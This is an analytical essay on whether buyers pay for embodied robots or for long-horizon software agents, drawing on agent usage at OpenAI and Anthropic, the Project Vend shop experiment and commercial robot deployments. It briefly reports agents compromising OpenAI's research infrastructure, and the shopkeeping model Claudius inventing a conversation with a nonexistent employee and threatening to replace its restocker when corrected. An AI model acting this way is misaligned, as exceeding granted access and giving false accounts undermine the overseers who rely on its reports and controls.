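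More agent time doesn't necessarily mean that agents are pursuing longer-term goals. In October the agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. That could be one large project or 46 one-hour jobs. Much of the work ran in parallel, since by mid-month more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents working at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen. OpenAI says that researchers were delegating longer tasks over time, but it also reported in September that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

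People also remain involved while the agents work. In the six months before that report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks included at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix. At Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it could do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. METR's staff, who spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, heard that research there advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through independent AI contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

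Researchers at both companies still choose most of the goals. OpenAI's staff credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with a coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. So the demand so far is mostly for agents that can plan and carry out hours or days of work towards a goal someone else has set.

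Unsupervised software can do damage without controlling machinery. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. OpenAI's researchers kept increasing their use of agents afterwards, so the incident seems to have changed the conditions under which the company used agents more than its willingness to use them.

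Cost also limits demand. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Claude Opus 4.7 could work alone for 14 hours and build a software package that would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The computing cost $251. At $150 an hour, even two weeks of an engineer's time would cost $12,000.

Agents did less well on a harder task. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest whose entrants had already made it about 33 times faster. People spent roughly $2,500 on each further improvement of 1%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR calculated the budget below which an agent was better value than a person, which ranged from nothing to $3,300. Agents can therefore be extremely cheap for building something well specified but poor value for finding an improvement that experts have missed. Both kinds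 of work may take a person weeks, so the length of a task alone doesn't determine what buyers will pay for.

### A shop run by a language model

Coding agents work on things that are already digital, but Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave a language model a business with physical stock. *Project Vend* (2025), the first account of the experiment, describes a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

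The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit without running out of money. It searched the web for products, decided what to stock, set prices, kept notes on its cash and answered customers on a messaging service. It could change the prices on the tablet, but for anything physical it had to email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves. Its instructions included an hourly fee for their labour. Andon's staff also acted as the wholesalers, without telling the model.

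Under Claudius, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It bought metal cubes after a customer asked for one, then sold them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It also offered Anthropic's employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that they were nearly all of its customers, it announced a plan to end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

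Claudius once invented a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models took over the shop, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent got better records of its customers and of what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but this helped little. Simple procedures worked better, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weekly losses became rare, but the shop was still easy to exploit. When journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give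 away almost everything, including a games console, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

People moved the stock in both phases of Project Vend, so the improvement did not come from robotics. The early losses came from bad decisions about prices and customers, which an agent able to fill its own shelves would also have made. The project shows that software can run a business that handles physical goods, at first badly and then somewhat better, with no hardware of its own beyond a payment tablet. It is weak evidence about which AI systems markets favour, because the customers were paying for snacks, and Anthropic and Andon Labs were paying for research.

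### Hiring people to do the physical work

Claudius had its helpers arranged in advance, but an agent could also find its own. In February 2026 the programmer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where people list their skills and hourly rates so that AI agents can book them for errands. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, signed up and earned nothing. One agent offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but the errand turned out to be publicity for an AI start-up, and Rogers didn't do it. Agents can therefore offer people physical work, but the site's early activity is a poor measure of demand because much of it was promotional.

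The most obvious cost of a human helper is wages. If a shop like Claudius's needed two half-hour visits a week at $20 an hour, it would pay about $90 a month, while Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for a humanoid robot. Even a full-time helper at that wage would cost only about $3,400 a month. The shop's owner could gain a great deal from software that chose better products and still have no reason to pay for a robot.

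A human helper also adds delay, which matters more when the business moves quickly. Gwern's argument about waiting for a person applies best to long chains of quick steps. A shop that waits three days for a delivery loses almost nothing if someone takes another hour to unpack it, but a cooling plant that changes its settings every five minutes would lose much more by relying on a person to turn the valves.

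Finally, a person asked to carry out an agent's physical tasks can refuse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would class such an agent's surroundings as "mediated", because its plans affect physical objects only if people cooperate. A helper could decline to stock something illegal, or notice that a delivery address makes no sense. This is weaker protection than an approval step, because the helper sees one errand and may not know the plan behind it, while someone who approves the plan can judge the whole. The agent can also offer the job to someone else if the first helper refuses. A company that relies on its workers to catch bad instructions would have to tell them what the instructions are for and pay them even when they refuse.

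### Whether an agent needs a body

Some researchers would object that none of this software is an agent, because agency requires a body. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argue that an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms that arise from its own needs. A bacterium swimming towards sugar qualifies, since it will die if it fails to feed itself, but a coding agent does not, because nothing happens to it if it fails at its task.

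By that standard, most robots aren't agents either. A welding arm and a Waymo have bodies, but neither has to keep itself alive, and both follow norms their engineers supplied. The definition separates living things from robots and software alike, so it gives no reason to expect buyers to prefer robots to software.

A claim about markets needs only a functional sense of agency, which concerns what a system does. It can be stated without the word "agent", as a prediction that companies will pay for software that chooses and revises a long chain of steps towards a goal. Whether the software has needs of its own may matter a great deal for other questions, such as whether anyone can wrong it, but OpenAI's researchers can ask it to find a bug without settling that.

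The objection matters more commercially if it is a prediction that systems without bodies will remain less capable. In *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024), Giuseppe Paolo, Jonas Gonzalez-Billandon and Balázs Kégl present embodied AI as the next fundamental step towards artificial general intelligence. They contrast it with large language models, which learn from a fixed dataset, and argue that an embodied agent needs perception, action, memory and learning. If they are right, the capabilities of software agents will reach a limit, and companies that want more capable systems will have to pay for embodiment.

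Claudius offers some support for this. A shopkeeper who had to live on the shop's earnings would probably have stopped the discounts for good, and a system that had learned about itself by acting in the world might not have claimed to own a blazer. But newer models, better records and a few procedures improved results in the second phase. Coding agents also have at least limited versions of most of the four components. They receive the results of their actions, keep a record of what they have tried, and can learn by trial and error during training, although they usually stop learning once they are in use.

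The growth in METR's time horizons is evidence against a low ceiling on what agents can do without a body, at least in software. Designing a useful test or scoring a philosophical argument doesn't obviously require a body, so the weak results on judgement don't clearly support such a ceiling. A low ceiling is more plausible for physical work, where METR's horizons were far shorter.

Demand for AI that works on long tasks can therefore grow without more demand for AI that directly controls machinery. This has already happened inside OpenAI, where researchers gave agents longer tasks and far more computing power in 2026, but no machinery to control. Even a business that sells physical goods can use software for planning and pay people to do the physical work.

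Cheap planning software might still create demand for robots indirectly. If software took over the purchasing and scheduling at a warehouse, the wages of the people who move the boxes would become a larger share of its costs, and the owner would have more reason to reduce that expense. But robots bought for that purpose, like GXO's Digits, would need almost no ability to plan.

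## What the cases show about market pressure

The buyers of the systems described so far wanted different things, from fast share trades to repeated welds. The table compares these systems and includes Google Maps as the standard example of a tool.

| System | Approval step | Route to the world | Length and openness of the goal | What the buyer paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | The driver accepts or ignores each suggestion | Advice | One trip; the app finds the route | Nothing, since directions are free to drivers |
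| Knight Capital's order router | None for individual orders | Digital action | One customer order; method mostly fixed | Fast execution |
| Google's cooling system, 2016 | Operators vetted each recommendation | Advice | Short; the system chose settings within fixed limits | Lower energy use |
| Google's cooling system, 2018 | None for individual settings | Commands to machinery | As in 2016 | Lower energy use with less work for operators |
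| Factory welding arm | None for individual welds | Commands to machinery | Seconds; engineers fix the method | Repeated physical work |
| Digit humanoid at GXO | None for individual moves | Commands to machinery | One tote at a time; method mostly fixed | Moving totes, with no return so far |
| Waymo robotaxi | None; remote staff give advice on request | Commands to machinery | One ride of about 16 minutes; the car finds the route | A ride without a driver |
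| Coding agent | Depends on the user's settings | Digital action | Hours or days; the agent finds much of the method | Finished programming work |
| Claudius, the shopkeeper | None for ordinary prices and purchases | Digital action and instructions to people | A month or more; very open | Research |

The goal column leaves out how many constraints a system has to satisfy at once, so Waymo ranks lower here than on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity.

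No system in the table both commands machinery and pursues a long, open goal. Such products may exist elsewhere, since the table isn't a representative sample of the market, but sales of the listed systems can't be direct evidence of demand for the combination. The systems with the longest goals also aren't the least supervised. The welding arm and the order router have very short goals and nobody approves their individual actions, while people often stay involved with software agents. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, though this is probably an overestimate because the automatic classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

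### Six economic pressures

Chan and colleagues expect more agentic systems to be cheaper because they need less human intervention, and more effective because they can search a wider range of solutions. More specific market pressures affect particular properties.

Speed matters mainly for the approval step, since a person can't approve share orders as fast as a router sends them. But it can also count against giving a large planning model direct control of a machine. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a test in which a team at the robotics company Galbot had OpenAI's general model guide a simulated walking robot over an obstacle course. A 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, so the team had to pause the simulated physics for nearly three hours in total, which would be impossible with a real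 robot.

Buyers who want to save on wages can favour either physical embodiment or goal-directed agency, depending on whose work they hope to automate. Forecasts of the humanoid market range from $2 billion by 2032 to $5 trillion by 2050, and most add up the pay of workers whom robots might displace, according to R&D World's *NVIDIA-backed robotics startup RLWRLD targets dexterous labor worth trillions with RLDX-1*. A manager at a Lotte hotel, who folds napkins in front of body cameras to produce training data for the start-up RLWRLD, thinks humanoids could eventually do 30% to 40% of the behind-the-scenes preparation for events. Automating the napkin folding requires a robot with hands, while automating the planning of the banquet requires software that can keep track of suppliers, guests and deadlines for weeks.

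Equipment costs affect whether a company buys robots and which kind it chooses. According to R&D World, specialised automation is cheaper and more capable than a humanoid where a company can rebuild its workflow around machines. Amazon now runs more than a million robots. A software agent avoids this equipment cost, but its computing bill grows with the length of the job.

Liability is usually a reason to keep an approval step, because the person who accepts an output is an obvious person to hold responsible. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes. Otherwise, they warn, the developer, the company that deploys the system and the user can each blame the others. Liability can also be a reason to buy a robot. Boston Dynamics advertises an inspection service in which its four-legged robot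 Spot looks for spills and debris, and lists lower fines and potential liability among the benefits. People can still decide what to do about the hazards Spot finds.

The need for training data bears mostly on embodiment, because developers can find far more text and code than recordings of people handling objects. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) reports that Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. A company might therefore place robots with customers at a loss to collect data, and such a deployment would be weak evidence that the customers valued the robots' work.

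Buyers can safely hand over longer tasks when mistakes are easy to check for and undo. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible. It also notes that users can test and compare software before releasing it, whereas checking work in some other fields takes as much expertise as producing it. Being able to undo a mistake matters more as a task gets longer. At 98% success per step, Figure's 61-step dishwasher job would succeed only 29% of the time. If the system noticed each failure, undid it and retried once with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99.96% of the time and the whole job about 98% of the time. Coding agents can often undo and retry a failed step in this way, which robots often can't do.

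### Five inferences and their missing premises

Robot sales are evidence that markets favour goal-directed agents only if buyers are paying for a robot's ability to choose and revise a long plan. A typical industrial arm has no such ability, and a long running time doesn't show that a robot has it. In a trial at a Siemens electronics factory, a humanoid with a wheeled base moved 60 containers an hour and ran for more than eight hours, according to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*, but each move probably had little effect on the next. There would be better evidence that buyers value planning if they paid extra for a robot with a planner when they could buy the same robot without one.

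Weak humanoid sales would show that markets favour tools only if buyers were rejecting the robots' independence. They could equally be rejecting the clumsy hands or the price, and a company that turns down a humanoid may buy a conventional robot arm, which also acts without approval. The premise that sales are weak may also be going out of date. Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* reports that the Chinese company AgiBot produced its 15,000th robot in June 2026. That total is more than twice the number of humanoids that the International Federation of Robotics counted as sold by all makers for industrial and professional use in 2025, though some of AgiBot's robots may not have been sold or put to work.

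An experiment in StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) separates poor planning from poor physical control. GPT-6 Astra attempted 42 kinds of simulated household and workshop tasks, five times each. In one condition, it chose an object and a path, and a special command moved the object along that path without the robot's arm. The object still obeyed simulated physics, so it stopped if it hit something. The model succeeded in 76.2% of attempts this way, but in only 22.5% when it drove the arm through an existing control program. On the long-horizon tasks, the success rates were 70% and 7.5%.

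The gap overstates the arm's share of the problem, because the model also had better measuring tools and a higher reasoning setting in the first condition. With the same tools and setting, it succeeded 59.2% of the time when it had to use the arm. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points is a fairer estimate of how much physical control lowered its success rate. In both comparisons, the model could plan many tasks that it couldn't carry out with the arm, so a buyer might reject such a robot without having any complaint about its planning.

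People sometimes cite the success of coding agents as evidence that markets favour AI that controls machinery, which it is only if the reasons for buying coding agents also apply to machinery. Some of them do, since a factory owner would also like to save labour. But coding agents sell partly because their users can run tests and restore old files, whereas a failed physical attempt often changes the scene irreversibly, according to *Auriga Technical Report*. The argument also assumes that the buyer has no cheaper way to get the physical work done, such as having people do it, as when people restocked the shelves for Claudius.

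AI kept away from hardware can still have physical effects if people act on its output or other machines use it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's category of "mediated" environments exists because people do act on such output. A coding agent that never sends a command to a motor could write a faulty update that a technician installs in a thousand cars. Software can also affect people's lives on a large scale through prices. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States, and higher rents can force people to move. Keeping AI away from hardware does have some value, because people can refuse its instructions.

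Finally, removing human approval gives a system long-term goals only if it also changes what the system is trying to achieve or how far ahead it plans. Google's cooling software kept much the same aim when operators stopped vetting its settings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute longer-range planning to better reasoning and memory, and they think limited memory severely restricts the long-term goals of many language models.

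This last inference reflects a real correlation between more complex tasks and less human involvement. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. It offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users, who tend to allow more independence, may also bring harder tasks. In both explanations, the long task comes first and the loss of approval follows. Removing approval can still make an existing plan more consequential, because a person who reviews each step may change the plan along the way.

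### The case that the properties travel together

Someone who accepts all five corrections could still expect companies to end up buying both embodiment and agency. Physical work that varies from day to day needs planning, one general model can serve both software and robots, and profits from one product can pay for the other. If so, demand for either property would tend to produce more of the other, even if buyers wanted only one.

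On planning, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that most tasks in the physical world are complex and require several steps. The Galbot team's experiments show how much a planner and a movement model can gain from each other. On ten simulated two-armed tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 26% of attempts by itself and 48% when it could accept or correct the movements that a trained robot model proposed. The robot model's published results imply a success rate of about 16% on the same mix of tasks. In the combined system, the robot model supplied 86% of the control steps, and Astra generated or corrected the rest.

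However, on ten other tasks, mostly picking up objects with one arm and putting them down, Astra succeeded in 98% of attempts without the robot model and 92% with it. The robot model had no training on those tasks, and its suggestions may have hindered Astra. So the value of combining the two depends on how well the robot model suits the task.

The argument from general models is stronger, because progress made for one market can carry over to the other at little extra cost. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compared general language models with 40 robot-control models on the same simulated benchmark, RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 22.5%, compared with 0.9% for the older GPT-5.5. Companies that pay for a better coding model may therefore also be funding a better robot planner without intending to.

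General models can also speed up robotics without running inside a robot. DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated exercises from a real scene and to investigate why robots failed at tasks, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The robot model developed this way could still be narrow, so using general models in development makes robots cheaper without necessarily giving them longer-term goals.

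Products can also be connected through shared money and factories. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng uses the same AI model in its electric cars and its humanoid, IRON, and will build the robot in its existing factories, according to Live Science. Car sales can therefore cover some of the robot's development costs. But this depends on how the company decides to invest. A profitable seller of coding agents could invest in robots or in more computing for its coding agents, which might pay off sooner. If it chose robots, that would show what its managers expected to sell, but its customers would have paid only for code.

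### Language models in commercial robots

Language models reached paying robot customers in 2026, though mostly for limited jobs. On 8 April, Boston Dynamics switched every customer enrolled in its visual-inspection service to a version based on Google's Gemini models. The service can read gauges, count pallets and detect puddles, and it displays the reasoning behind each answer. Customers must share their data so that Boston Dynamics can improve the models. This is clear evidence of commercial use, but the model interprets images and doesn't need to make a long plan. In a more ambitious use, a Gemini model turns a spoken or written request into a series of actions for Spot, but Boston Dynamics presents this as research for developers to experiment with.

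Google also offers the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, separately to developers through the same service as its other Gemini models. A developer can connect it to programs that move a robot's arms or steer its base, so the planner and the body can come from different suppliers.

The closest case to a working commercial combination of embodiment and goal-directed agency is a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into trays in the order each car on the line required. One Google model tracked the workflow while another moved the robot's arms and hands, according to IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*. DeepMind reported a success rate of 96%. The workflow model did useful work on a live production line, but the factory had already set which parts to fetch and in what order. The movement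 model is available only to DeepMind's robotics partners, and Infobae reports that DeepMind has announced no price.

These examples support the view that more products will combine planning and embodiment. They are much weaker evidence that customers want robots with long-term, open-ended goals. Mercedes wanted the right brackets in the right tray, and planning a few minutes ahead may always be enough for that kind of job.

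### Naming the property

The link between physical embodiment and goal-directed agency is empirical, so its strength can change as prices fall and models improve. Neither property is part of the definition of the other, since welding arms are robots without long-term goals and coding agents have such goals without being robots. If robots had long-term goals by definition, robot sales would automatically be evidence of demand for those goals.

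Total robot sales don't measure demand for planners, and they won't even if most robots eventually contain one. The same is true of phone sales and cameras. Phone sales in 1995 were no evidence of demand for cameras, because phones didn't have them. Almost every phone sold today has a camera, partly because the same screen, battery and processor serve both functions, but finding out what buyers will pay for a camera still requires comparing phones with better and worse ones.

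Several claims about markets still hold when they specify which property markets favour. Companies tend to stop approving individual actions when the delay and labour of approval cost more than the mistakes it would catch. This is Gwern's argument if "agent" means only a system that acts without approval. Share trading and data-centre cooling both support it. Robotaxis support a similar claim about wages, although Waymo has yet to show that replacing drivers is profitable.

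The market for direct control of machinery is well established where the work is repetitive or the objective is fixed. Manufacturers have bought millions of robots for such work, and building owners are buying software that adjusts their heating and cooling. Demand for long-horizon goal pursuit is newer and so far strongest in programming, where mistakes are relatively easy to find and reverse. Much of the detailed evidence for this demand comes from AI companies that use their own agents, so it is less certain how much other customers will pay, or how long a task they will pay an agent to do.

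The claim that markets favour machines with long-term, open-ended goals is still a forecast. It could come true if general models keep improving at physical work and buyers then ask robots to manage whole projects. Drexler's claim that goals will stay limited is also a forecast. Most of the purchases described here are compatible with it, because the buyer had already decided what the system was for.
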